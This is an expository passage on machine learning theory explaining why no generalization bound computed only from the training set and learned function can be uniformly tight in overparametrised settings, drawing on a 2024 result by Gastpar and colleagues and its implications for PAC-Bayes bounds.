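A valid bound may be tight only for some algorithms and data distributions. A bound is *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for all of them. In 2024, Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger published *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, titled in reply to the ranking study by Jiang and colleagues. They proved that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight in the overparametrised setting, where the model can fit far more labels than the training set contains.

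Suppose each input in a very large set is given one of two true labels at random, and only the labels of a small training set are revealed. One algorithm returns a random labelling that agrees with the training set, so its error is about one half. Another happens to have the true labelling built in and always returns it, so its error is zero. In both cases, the learned function is equally likely to be any labelling that agrees with the training data. A formula that uses only the training set and the learned function cannot distinguish the two cases, so its estimate of the error must be far off in at least one of them.

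This limitation applies to bounds based on norms, margins or flatness, and to PAC-Bayes certificates computed from the data and the final weights. It still applies with a data-dependent prior if the rule for choosing the prior uses only the training set. An ordinary held-out test avoids it, but only because the algorithm isn't allowed to fit the held-out examples.

The bounds based on training noise also depend on the algorithm. For bounds of this kind, Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well on a rich enough family of distributions, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. To learn from few examples, the algorithm must favour some functions over others that fit equally well. If one of the others is the true function, the training set can look the same as if a favoured function were true, and the error can be high.

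These theorems do not rule out bounds that are tight for particular algorithms or particular kinds of data, such as natural images. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior expresses assumptions about the data or the algorithm. A prior that favours the functions that occur in practice can give a tight bound for those functions if one accepts a loose bound for others.
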